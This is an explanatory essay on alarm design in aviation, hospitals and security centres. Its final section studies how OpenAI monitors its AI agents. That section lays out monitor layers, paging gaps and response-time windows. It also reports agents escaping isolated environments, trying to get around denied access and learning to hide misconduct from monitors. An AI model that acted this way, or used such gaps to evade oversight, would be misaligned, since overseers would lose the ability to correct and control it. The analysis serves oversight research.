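Helios Airways Flight 522, a Boeing 737, left Larnaca in Cyprus on 14 August 2005 with 121 people on board. The pilots had not noticed that the switch controlling cabin pressure was set to manual, so the cabin did not pressurise as the aircraft climbed. According to *B733, en-route, northwest of Athens Greece, 2005*, a warning horn sounded about five and a half minutes after take-off, at around 12,000 feet.

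The 737 used the same intermittent horn to warn of low cabin pressure and of an aircraft not correctly set up for take-off. The European aviation regulator, EASA (2009), reported that the crew took the horn for a false take-off warning. They kept climbing. Lacagnina (2007) recounts in *Missed Opportunities* that, at about 16,000 feet, the captain told the airline's operations staff that he had a take-off configuration warning.

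More warnings followed, including a general caution light and a light showing that the passengers' oxygen masks had dropped. Lack of oxygen then incapacitated the pilots. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying until it ran out of fuel, and everyone on board died. The Greek investigators named the crew's failure to identify the warnings and the reason for them as one of three direct causes, according to FlightGlobal's *Arguments and controversy surround crash report*.

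The horn covered two alarm categories, because a crew that hears it on the runway should abandon the take-off and a crew that hears it in the air should put on oxygen masks. The pilots could in principle have identified the warning, since a take-off warning makes no sense in an aircraft that is already climbing. Instead, they seem to have concluded from this that the take-off warning was faulty, which was reasonable given the alarm they thought they were hearing. Lack of oxygen also impairs judgement, so the longer they took to identify the horn, the less able they were to do it.

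The Greek investigators called for better procedures for interpreting and responding to the horn, according to the Cyprus Mail's *SUMMARY of the Greek Air Accident Investigating Committee report*. The American regulator, the FAA, writes that the accident cast doubt on the assumptions behind using one horn for both purposes, and that it led to changes in the 737's cockpit, including separate warning lights for the two conditions. With a labelled light, the crew don't have to remember what the horn means, whereas a procedure helps only if they think to use it.

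On a more recent flight, the crew responded correctly. On 17 May 2025, a 737 carrying cargo was nearing its descent into Edinburgh when the cabin altitude warning sounded. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reports that the pilots put on their masks and made an emergency descent. The commander did not discover until after levelling off that both switches for the air supply were off. The crew had to recognise the warning, but they did not need to know its cause before acting, because the first steps are the same whatever has made the pressure fall.

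### A light without a sound

The opposite fault, too little warning, contributed to a helicopter accident in 1983. A British Airways Sikorsky S-61N carrying passengers to the Isles of Scilly flew into the sea in fog, and 20 of the 26 people on board died. According to Patterson's *Guidelines for the Design of Auditory Warning Sounds*, the pilots were apparently busy looking outside for land and did not see a yellow light flashing behind the control column to show that they were dangerously low. The helicopter had no warning sound, and Patterson says no helicopter had one until this accident.

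The investigators concluded that a sound would almost certainly have prevented the accident. This judgement is hypothetical but plausible, because people hear a sound wherever they are looking, and these pilots could have climbed at once if they had known their height. The silent low-altitude warnings at American en route centres have the same weakness, because a controller who is looking elsewhere can miss them.

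A sound would have solved only the problem of noticing, however. The Helios pilots heard their horn and still misunderstood it.

### How a crew coped on Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when one of its four engines broke apart. Debris damaged about 650 wires, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and the display that monitors the aircraft's systems filled with warning messages. ATSB's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) reports that the crew completed the required actions for a "multitude of system failures" and landed safely in Singapore.

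The crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the first set of procedures. They had that long because the aircraft could still fly, so they held their altitude and circled near the airport. At Milford Haven, the operators had 11 minutes to deal with the final flood of alarms while conditions at the plant worsened.

The display also showed the crew where to start, because it ranks faults by urgency and lists the steps for each. The pilots could take one message, complete its steps and go on to the next, without having to remember what dozens of different signals meant. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* (2010) reports that investigators drew attention in their preliminary account to how thoroughly and systematically the crew did this. The crew also used their own judgment when messages showed that the fuel was out of balance, and decided against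 pumping it between tanks because they could not tell whether the damaged fuel system was sound.

There were also five pilots in the cockpit: a captain, a first officer, a second officer, another captain training to examine other pilots, and a third captain supervising that training (Sullivan, 2010, *Qantas Flight 32*). Some could fly and talk to air traffic control while others dealt with messages or checked decisions. The last two captains were there only because of the training, so a normal crew would have had less help.

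We can't tell from this one flight which of these advantages was decisive. Time seems the most important, because even a well-ordered list with clear instructions would have been little use if the crew had only ten minutes to finish it. The case does show that a large number of messages doesn't always overwhelm a crew.

### What case reports can and cannot establish

A single well-documented accident can establish that a mechanism is real. In the Helios accident, trained pilots mistook a cabin pressure warning for a take-off warning in mid-climb, when both warnings used the same horn. A designer can reasonably remove a shared horn without waiting for a second accident.

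A single accident can't show how often crews misread the horn. Suppose, with invented figures, that the horn sounds in flight 1,000 times, that crews misread it 50 times, and that all but one of those crews realise their mistake in time. Investigators then have one wreck to examine, and they can't tell from it whether crews misread the horn 5% of the time or 50%.

Most of the process-plant consoles that Reising and Montgomery studied had gone through an alarm flood about as large as the one at Three Mile Island. Floods of that size don't usually end in an explosion, or those companies would have had a great many. Something else must also go wrong, such as a valve not being in the position the operators believe it is in, and investigators rarely have a matching case in which only the alarms were different.

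These cases can't show how many alarm categories would have been right, either. The Helios and helicopter accidents support adding a distinct signal, while Three Mile Island and Milford Haven support having fewer alarms. These lessons are compatible, but investigators did not test how the same accident would have gone with different numbers of categories, such as six and ten. Investigators also know which alarm mattered, so they can easily overestimate how much it should have stood out to the operators.

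Near-misses would help fill the gap, but investigators seldom examine cases in which operators coped. The Edinburgh flight and Qantas 32 are exceptions, although the engine failure on Qantas 32 would have justified an inquiry on its own. Published incidents involving AI agents are skewed in the same way, because they usually become known when something goes wrong.

Some near-misses appear in voluntary reports. MiGFlug's *Helios 522* quotes an American airline pilot who described misinterpreting the same horn eight months before the crash. The pilot wrote that the crew might have kept looking for the wrong fault until they passed out if the first officer had not remembered the horn's other meaning. IRE's *Analysis shows Boeing 737 cockpit alarm often ignored by pilots* summarises a later analysis of such reports by the trade paper Travel Weekly, which found that 737 crews had frequently ignored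 the horn. This is better evidence than a single accident that the problem was widespread, but it does not give a rate, because pilots who recognise the horn at once have little reason to file a report.

Near-misses are useful only if people also act on them. More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, analysed how the water level in this kind of reactor could rise while the pressure fell. This combination later misled the operators. The President's Commission found that he sent his analysis to the manufacturer and the regulator, but that neither warned the companies that ran the reactors.

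## Classifier alerts in hospitals and security centres

Accident investigators seldom learn how many warnings people handled correctly, but hospital prescribing software logs each warning and what the doctor did next. These logs cover tens of thousands of warnings and show that doctors dismiss most of them. The software finds risky drug combinations by checking a fixed list. Hospitals also use classifiers to predict which patients are developing sepsis, and companies use them to sort alerts about possible computer intrusions.

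### Drug warnings in three tiers

When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs and warns if any pair is on its list of interactions. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared these warnings at two American academic medical centres from February 2004 to February 2005. Both centres used the same checking service, but only one displayed the warnings differently according to severity. Doctors accepted a warning by changing the order.

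| | Tiered centre | Untiered centre |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Accepted, all warnings | 29% | 10% |
| Accepted, most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Accepted, moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% figure does not measure whether doctors found the warnings convincing, because the most severe warnings at the tiered centre were hard stops that kept a doctor from ordering both drugs.

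The moderately severe warnings make a fairer comparison, because doctors at both centres could override them. Doctors at the tiered centre accepted nearly three times as large a share of these warnings as doctors at the other centre. A slide from a meeting of the US health research agency AHRQ, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, attributes this to less alert fatigue, since fewer warnings interrupted doctors at the tiered centre. That is plausible, but the centres also had different doctors and patients.

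Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later made the opposite change. In 2015 it replaced its own outpatient prescribing system, which had strongly separated tiers, with one from Epic, a large hospital software vendor. *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) compared the last six months of the old system with the first six of the new one.

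| Tier | Old system | New system, as the hospital set it up |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | Doctor had to cancel one of the drugs | Interrupted the doctor, who could dismiss it |
| Moderate | Doctor could go ahead after giving a reason | Interrupted the doctor, who could dismiss it |
| Least severe | A line of text on the ordering screen | Interrupted the doctor, who could dismiss it |

The old system had three real alarm categories, because each tier required something different of the doctor. In the new system, the tiers differed only in colour, icon and label. The warnings also came later, in a batch when the doctor signed the orders, and one click dismissed the whole batch.

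Interruptions rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Doctors' acceptance of alerts fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe tier and from 29.3% to 7.5% for the moderate tier, so they accepted both at nearly the same rate.

The new system used a longer list of interactions, and doctors may have been right to dismiss many of the extra warnings. Wright and colleagues therefore looked at drug pairs that were on both lists. For five of the most severe pairs, doctors received 172 warnings on the old system and 173 on the new. The old system forced a change every time, while doctors using the new one made a change 28 times (16%).

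For six moderately severe pairs, acceptance fell from 27% to 8%, but this exaggerates how much doctors' behaviour changed. Warnings for these pairs more than doubled, from 2,541 to 5,685, although doctors wrote about as many orders as before. The researchers could not explain such changes. The number of accepted warnings fell by only about a third, from 682 to 463. If the new system was repeating warnings about the same patients, the acceptance rate would have fallen even if doctors had made the same decisions.

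In March 2016 the hospital stopped showing the least severe warnings unless a doctor asked for them. This halved the number of interaction warnings, but acceptance rose only from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe tier and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the moderate one. Wright and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue contributed to the earlier fall in acceptance, but less than the loss of distinct tiers and other changes to how doctors worked.

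However, this was a weaker test of fatigue than it sounds, because doctors also received other warnings, such as those about allergies and doses. The total number of warnings fell by only a fifth, from 35 to 28 per 100 orders. The case for tiers also relies on the earlier study, which Wright and colleagues describe as a before-and-after comparison of one system, but Paterno and colleagues describe as covering two centres over the same period.

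Both studies support tiers that change what the doctor has to do, but neither shows that a colour or label has much effect when every warning can be dismissed the same way.

### What an override means

Doctors override most drug interaction warnings in almost every setting studied. The preprint *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), which had not been peer-reviewed, covered 44 studies and estimated an average override rate of 79.8%. Individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

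Labelling a warning "very severe" doesn't stop doctors from overriding it. At one large teaching hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 very severe warnings between 2019 and 2021, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, so most of the overrides they reviewed were probably reasonable. Half of all the warnings were about one combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software also checked for interacting drugs over too long a period, and it didn't use patient data such as heart measurements, which help show whether a combination is dangerous.

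The severity label therefore described the worst harm a pair of drugs could do, while the doctor wanted to know whether the combination was likely to harm this patient. A high priority level took the place of a certainty level, which the software did not provide.

Other overrides are mistakes. In the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the share of overrides of drug interaction alerts that experts judged appropriate ranged from 0 to 95% across studies. Experts rating the same overrides agreed closely, so careless rating doesn't explain the spread. The studies differed in their warnings, hospitals and criteria for an appropriate override. An override rate is therefore as hard to interpret as the response rates of nurses and air traffic controllers.

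Patients' health would be a better test, but few researchers have measured it. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched 35 years of literature and found eight suitable studies, with 43,413 patients. The warnings had a modest effect on prescribing. The odds of a harmful interaction were 14% lower with warnings, but the margin of error ran from 44% lower to 34% higher. These studies are too small to show whether the warnings prevent a good deal of harm or none.

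### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths, so an early alert could be very valuable. No single reading identifies sepsis, so Epic's model combines test results, vital signs, drugs and other records into a score. Hospitals choose the threshold above which an alert appears.

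Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. The table shows all four outcomes, calculated from their totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Only 183 of the 843 patients it detected had not received antibiotics promptly. Roughly one in 38 stays with an alert therefore involved a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late, which is when an alert can help most.

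These results were much worse than Epic's own. The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of a classifier, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* puts the AUC at 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

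The results differed partly because Epic and the Michigan team defined success differently. Epic had trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. A model that uses a patient's drug orders as input may score well by detecting sepsis that a doctor already suspects, which doesn't help that doctor.

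*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports a similar effect of timing in two Houston emergency departments. The model gave an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 visits, and the patient had sepsis in 31% of the visits with alerts. When the researchers counted only sepsis within a six-hour window, 7.6% of alerts were correct and the model caught 14.7% of cases. The median warning time was zero minutes, so at least half of the alerts gave no advance notice.

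Results also varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside evaluations of the first model found AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. The first used one formula with the same weights at every hospital. The second combines many decision trees, which Epic's software trains on each hospital's records, and uses an internationally agreed definition of sepsis.

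The new version ranks patients better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It also reports a high number of alerts, few of them true, and performance that varied considerably between institutions. Better ranking did not make the alert load manageable, because most hospital patients do not have sepsis. The researchers recommend that hospitals test the model on their own patients and find ways to silence some alerts.

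An Epic spokesperson told the journalist Anuja Vaidya that the current model's local features address the differences between sites, and cited the same 2026 study as independent validation. The study supports the company on overall accuracy but found that large differences between sites remained.

### The queue in a security centre

In a security operations centre, an organisation's analysts review alerts about possible intrusions. The alerts come from programs that monitor computers and network traffic, some using fixed rules and others classifiers. They usually wait in a queue until an analyst opens them. The analyst has to decide which alerts to open and which to leave unopened, rather than recognise a sound or hurry to a bedside as hospital staff do.

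The queue can grow quickly. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,060 alerts in under six days from 44 servers at one company, all from six rules in a single monitoring program. About an eighth came from an attack the researchers staged. The average was 18 alerts every ten minutes, which would count as a permanent alarm flood in a process plant.

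A 2022 interview and survey study of security analysts by Alahmadi and colleagues has "99% false positives" in its title. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on sorting alerts, cites the study for analysts' perceptions. The 99% is therefore best read as describing how the work feels to analysts, not as a count of checked alerts.

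The 99% is a share of alerts, not of harmless events, so it isn't a false-alarm rate either. Some of the 99% may be correct alerts that need no action, such as one about an administrator's unusual but authorised command.

Ndichu and colleagues cite data from one large security centre in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At one minute per alert, analysts there would need more than four 40-hour weeks, on average, for every alert linked to an attack.

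Analysts cope by writing rules that suppress whole kinds of alert, skimming the queue for high-severity alerts, and relying too heavily on their tools' severity scores. Ndichu and colleagues, citing Alahmadi's study, warn that these habits create blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. Analysts may never notice an attacker whose actions set off only low-severity alerts.

### Adding up evidence about a user or machine

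Risk-based alerting is meant to make better use of weak alerts. Practitioners proposed it in 2018, and the software company Splunk and its users made it popular. Suppose a PDF reader crashes, someone creates a new user account, and a large amount of data leaves the network. None of these alone would justify an analyst's time, but all three on one machine within a day could mean that malware is stealing files.

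The usual system collects every alert in one place and gives it a risk score, for example based on its severity. It may raise the score if the machine is important. It then adds up the scores for each user or machine, or counts how many different rules each has set off. The system notifies an analyst only when the total or count crosses a threshold.

One company using the method reported that its share of true alerts rose from 7% to 33%, and another reported an 80% cut in alerts. Uetz and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal and tested the ideas behind the method. They ranked the original alerts rather than scoring machines, and used other alerts on the same machine as evidence. They argue that an analyst who learns only that a machine is risky still has to go through its alerts to find out why.

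The researchers used eight sets of alerts and knew which alerts came from an attack. The table gives the average AUC across the eight sets. AUC here is the chance that a true alert ranks above a false one.

| Alerts rank higher if | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Their rule has a high severity level | 0.72 |
| Many alerts hit the same machine within a minute | 0.81 |
| Several kinds of alert hit the same machine within an hour | 0.87 |
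| Their kind is rare that day | 0.48 |
| Their kind does not recur on a regular schedule | 0.57 |
| They score well on a weighted mix of all five | 0.92 |

Severity ranked alerts almost perfectly in two of the sets but no better than chance in two others, including the one from the real company. The variety of rules set off was a more dependable guide. A misconfigured program tends to set off the same rule repeatedly, while an intruder who moves through several steps sets off different ones.

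In a set with 51 true alerts and 1,768 false ones, an analyst with time to open only a tenth of the alerts would find 50 of the true ones by following the mix and about 8 by following severity. About 27% of the alerts opened by following the mix would be true, compared with 3% of the whole queue. In a harder set, with 44 true alerts among 9,186, the top tenth held 43 of the true ones, but more than 95% of the alerts the analyst opened would still be false.

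Results are likely to be worse in a working security centre, for several reasons. In seven of the eight sets the ordinary users were simulated, and all of the attacks were staged. True alerts made up between 1% and 98% of the alerts, depending on the set, compared with 0.01% in the large security centre. The researchers chose the weights for each set using only the other seven, which is good practice, but several sets came in pairs from the same simulated attack, so the weights had often been tuned on data closely related to the test set.

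The best results also involve a delay. They use alerts that arrive after the one being ranked as well as before it, so an analyst might have to wait half an hour for the score. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the average AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity alone. This drop removes most of the advantage for a centre that needs to rank alerts as soon as they arrive, although the researchers describe it as manageable.

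Uetz and colleagues didn't test the ranking on analysts either, but say such studies should come next. Analysts who distrust the order might check the low-ranked alerts anyway and save no time.

### Whether sorting systems help people

Many other systems sort security alerts automatically. Some filter out alerts that are probably harmless before anyone sees them. Others rank the queue or group related alerts into a single incident, and newer ones use language models to explain alerts to the analyst. Filtering is the riskiest because an analyst who works faster than expected can continue down a ranked list but can't reach an alert that a filter has removed. Ndichu and colleagues report that designers typically allow a filter to remove fewer than 2% of true alerts.

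Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of such systems and graded the evidence. Their main tables describe 29 of them in detail. Eight of the 29 have evidence from working security centres or trials of commercial products. The other 21 have weaker evidence, from public test data, simulations or small demonstrations, and include all eleven studies on grouping alerts into incidents.

Even the stronger studies mostly measure how well the software performs. One system cut false positives by 53% in a company's logs. Another, DeepCASE, groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once, and its developers report a 90% reduction in workload. These figures show how many alerts an analyst would no longer have to open, but not whether the analyst judges the remaining ones any better.

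A few studies involved people. Microsoft ran a randomised trial of its Security Copilot, an assistant built on a language model, with 149 novice analysts. Those who had the assistant were about 26% faster and 7% more accurate. But Microsoft was testing its own product, the participants knew whether they had it, and novices may have more to gain than experienced analysts. Another study followed 45 analysts for ten months and recorded what they asked GPT-4 to do, which was most often to explain or write commands. It did not measure whether their decisions improved.

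None of the 29 headline results measures fatigue directly. Ndichu and colleagues define it partly as a fall in the accuracy of an analyst's decisions over a shift, which researchers could test by adding known cases to the queue at different hours. Until someone does, the claim that sorting reduces fatigue rests on the assumption that analysts stay more attentive when they see fewer alerts. The Boston hospital's experience is a reason for caution, since halving one kind of warning there only slightly improved doctors' responses to the rest.

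### Tiers, actions and accuracy in use

Tiers changed behaviour in both settings, but for different reasons. Doctors responded to tiers that restricted what they could do, and largely disregarded the same distinction when it was only a label. Security analysts respond to labels because they can't open every alert and must choose among them. A poor label is therefore more harmful in a security centre. If severity ranks alerts no better than chance, as it did at the company Uetz and colleagues studied, analysts who skim by severity are in effect choosing at random while believing they are being selective.

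Operators don't always act on an alert, even when the action is clear. Drug interaction warnings call for cancelling one of the drugs, and doctors decline about four times in five. One reason may be that the warnings offer the wrong choices. O'Sullivan and colleagues list "Will monitor" among the most common reasons for an override, and Wright and colleagues note that many of the less severe pairs are safe if someone monitors the patient. Yet a doctor who orders the right blood test is still logged as having overridden the warning. Adding a tier with "order both and monitor" as the expected response would match what doctors do and make the remaining overrides easier to interpret.

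Sepsis alerts name a condition but may not specify what staff should do. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a more specific response in two children's emergency departments. When the score crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a short meeting about the child. This response suits an uncertain alert because staff can check the child together before anyone starts treatment. Most security alerts call only for investigation, and a risk score indicates how soon to begin but not what to look for.

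Classifiers were often less accurate when people other than their developers used them. The first sepsis model performed worse in Michigan than Epic had reported, and the second model's performance still varies between hospitals after local training. Security classifiers have a further problem because attackers and networks keep changing. Ndichu and colleagues cite research showing that tests overstate accuracy when they ignore the order of events, because a classifier can then learn from attacks that happened after the ones it is tested on. They recommend training on earlier alerts, testing on later ones, and reporting how performance declines over time.

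Retraining on analysts' decisions can keep a classifier up to date, but it can also entrench their mistakes. If tired analysts close alerts about a new kind of attack as harmless, a classifier trained on those decisions will start hiding similar alerts, and analysts will have fewer chances to notice the error. An attacker could exploit this by sending the system harmless-looking events first. Ndichu and colleagues found that nobody had built a formal, auditable way to use analysts' decisions in detection without causing the system to miss attacks in this way.

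## Alerts from monitors of AI systems

Security analysts mostly look for outside intruders, but AI developers also have to monitor their own agents, which already have access to company systems. OpenAI has described how many alerts from its monitors reach people and how quickly those people respond. Almost all the figures come from OpenAI itself, and they don't show how Anthropic, Google DeepMind or other developers handle such alerts.

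### About seven alerts a day

In March 2026 OpenAI explained how it monitors the coding agents its employees use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI built the monitor on its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The monitor examined each session after it ended, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use. Within 30 minutes it assigned a category and a severity level, and it sent suspicious cases to people.

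The monitor examined tens of millions of sessions in five months. No real session reached the top severity level, which covers rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming (an agent carrying out a hidden plan). About 1,000 sessions set off moderate-severity alerts, many because employees were deliberately testing the system. Members of a safety oversight team and a security incident team reviewed these alerts.

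A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, or at most one for every 10,000 sessions. The process industry's target of one alarm every ten minutes allows a single operator 144 a day, about twenty times as many.

That comparison makes the reviewers' job look easier than it probably is. A plant operator has about ten minutes for each alarm, while a reviewer may have to read hours of an agent's work to find out what it did and why. If each alert took an hour, seven would fill one person's working day. Alerts from deliberate tests may also come in batches, so the workload would vary from day to day.

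The published counts don't separate true alerts from false ones, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the positive predictive value. They also don't show how much serious misconduct the monitor missed, and OpenAI said it could not yet measure the miss rate confidently on real work. The monitor flagged every session that employees had reported separately, but a person had already noticed something wrong in those sessions, so they are a weak test of how well it finds what people overlook. It also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI described that test as easier than real use in several respects.

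The empty top level is also a problem for reviewers. People who almost never see a true case become less willing to report one, as the visual search experiments showed, and OpenAI's staff had no top-severity alert to practise on in five months of real work. Deliberate tests can give reviewers some practice, provided that they don't know which alerts are tests.

Because the March system examined sessions after they ended, its alerts could not stop an agent during a session, but they were useful for preventing repeats. In one case, an agent that was denied access to something tried to get around the restriction before settling on a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and reworded them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them. The company said faster review would make the monitor more useful for security and might eventually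 allow checks before an agent acts.

### From first screening to a person

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *OpenAI*.

OpenAI then changed its approach, publishing guidelines on 29 September for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines call for live monitoring that catches as many cases as possible, alerts to a person on call, and automatic pausing of the affected run. On 29 October, the company described a larger monitoring system with four layers, according to NDTV Profit.

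| Layer | What it does | Where cases go next |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Activation probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity | Flagged activity goes to layer 1, with a random 5% of the rest |
| 1: AI reviewer | A model examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools | Suspicious cases go to layer 2 |
| 2: AI investigators | Agents reconstruct what happened from the full history and can run code to check evidence | Sensitive work goes to layer 3; for other work, an investigator can alert people directly |
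| 3: Wider investigation | An investigator compares the agent's records with network logs, system data and earlier incidents | The investigator decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. This is reasonable because another program checks the alerts, so a false alarm at this stage uses computing time but doesn't interrupt anyone. The later layers use more computing power on fewer cases. For frontier training (the training of the most capable models) and internal use of Codex, its coding agent, OpenAI skips the probes and starts with the AI reviewer.

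The random 5% lets the company estimate how much misconduct the probes miss. If the later layers find three cases in that sample, the probes have probably missed about 60 in total, since the sample is a twentieth of what they let through. With only three cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 175. It could be higher still if the AI reviewer overlooks the same kinds of misconduct as the probes.

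A weakness of alerts about behaviour is that no second instrument measures deception. The last layer partly makes up for this. Network logs can confirm that an agent connected to an outside server, whatever the agent wrote about its work. They can't show why it connected, and they help little when an agent misleads a user about whether a task is finished.

A person sees only the cases that get through every layer, so a mistake at any layer can hide a real problem. How often that happens is unknown. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and invented transcripts. It says monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because it had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that the company gave no detection rates.

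### Two investigators for two responses

Layer 2 has separate investigators for security and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). The security investigator looks for incidents that may require someone to step in, such as an agent gaining access to a system without permission. The alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger.

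This divides cases by the response they need, as alarm categories should. Labels that describe behaviour don't do this reliably. An agent that falsely says it has run its tests and an agent that lies to cover up a theft of passwords have both deceived someone, but only the second calls for an urgent response. If both alerts were labelled "deception", the operator would have to work out which kind of case each one was.

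The split also makes it easier to handle cases that fit more than one category. If an agent steals data and then lies about it, the security team can contain the theft while alignment researchers study the lie, and neither team has to decide whether the case counts as theft or deception.

Findings that only need study are not alarms, but they can have large consequences later. Alignment reviewers compare reports across cases to find recurring patterns and serious failures. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI tracks misalignment flags during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. A steady rise in flags could stop a training run, even if each flag alone might justify only a note.

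During training, a model that receives a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct and continue it. OpenAI says it has seen this happen. Plant operators don't face this problem, because a pump can't learn to conceal that it is overheating. When a monitor flags an example in training, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. People can investigate or stop the run, but automatically lowering the reward could make later alerts less trustworthy.

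### Who gets paged, and when

OpenAI immediately pages its security team (sends an urgent message to someone on call) only for P0 alerts, its highest severity level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). It is unclear how long lower-level alerts wait for a person, which ones OpenAI only logs, and whether P0 is the same as the "highest severity" in the March figures.

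Whether anyone gets a page also depends on what the agent was doing. Diario TI gives the arrangements as of late October.

| Activity | When alerts can page someone |
|---|---|
| Frontier training | At any hour |
| Internal use of Codex | Never; paging is off |
| Everything else | During working hours |

So a top-severity alert about a Codex agent would presumably wait until someone looked for it. OpenAI's reason for these limits is that false alarms make it impractical to leave paging switched on around the clock for everything.

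Even a few false alarms can have this effect. Seven alerts a day, spread evenly, would put more than two into every eight-hour night. A control room operator, awake and at the desk, would barely be disturbed, but someone on call at home would be woken about twice a night, usually for no reason if most of the alerts were false. The alerts counted in March were of moderate severity, so they need not have paged anyone, but the example shows why limits for control rooms are a poor guide to paging.

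The current number of alerts may be very different from seven a day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. Wider coverage produces more alerts unless the investigating layers remove more of them.

Restricting pages to working hours leaves long gaps in coverage. A 40-hour week covers 24% of all hours. If working hours end at five on Friday and start again at nine on Monday, an alert just after five on Friday could wait almost 64 hours.

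SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's responders must pause the activity behind a high-priority alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This partly deals with slow responses. The rule resembles the binding one that Manzey and colleagues recommend for serious alarms that nobody can check, except that OpenAI's responders have a limited time to check.

The rule works only if somebody receives the alert. According to Diario TI, OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. Some critical alerts can already pause a job automatically while the investigation continues. Automatic pausing would cover nights and weekends, but each false alarm would interrupt legitimate work, so the false-alarm rate would still limit how widely OpenAI could use it.

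### Reported response times

The best-documented live alert came in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

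Three minutes is fast, and most of the delay came before anyone received the alert. This one incident does not show how quickly people usually respond, because the company chose to publish it and it happened in frontier training, the only activity for which people can be paged at any hour.

OpenAI says high-priority alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first alert when paging is on. The first alert may come some time after the misconduct began. For frontier training and internal Codex use, the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

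*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November. When a person or a monitoring system orders a research job to stop, Control Room cuts off the job's access to model output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it denies all research jobs' requests for model output. Its failure would be obvious at once, unlike that of a monitor that stops raising alerts.

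These figures give a rough idea of how long an agent could continue in a frontier training run if every step took its full time and nothing paused the job automatically.

| Step | Time allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor next checks the agent | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The alert reaches a person | 15 minutes | 45 minutes |
| The person dismisses it or orders a pause | 30 minutes | 75 minutes |
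| The job stops | 35 seconds | About 76 minutes |

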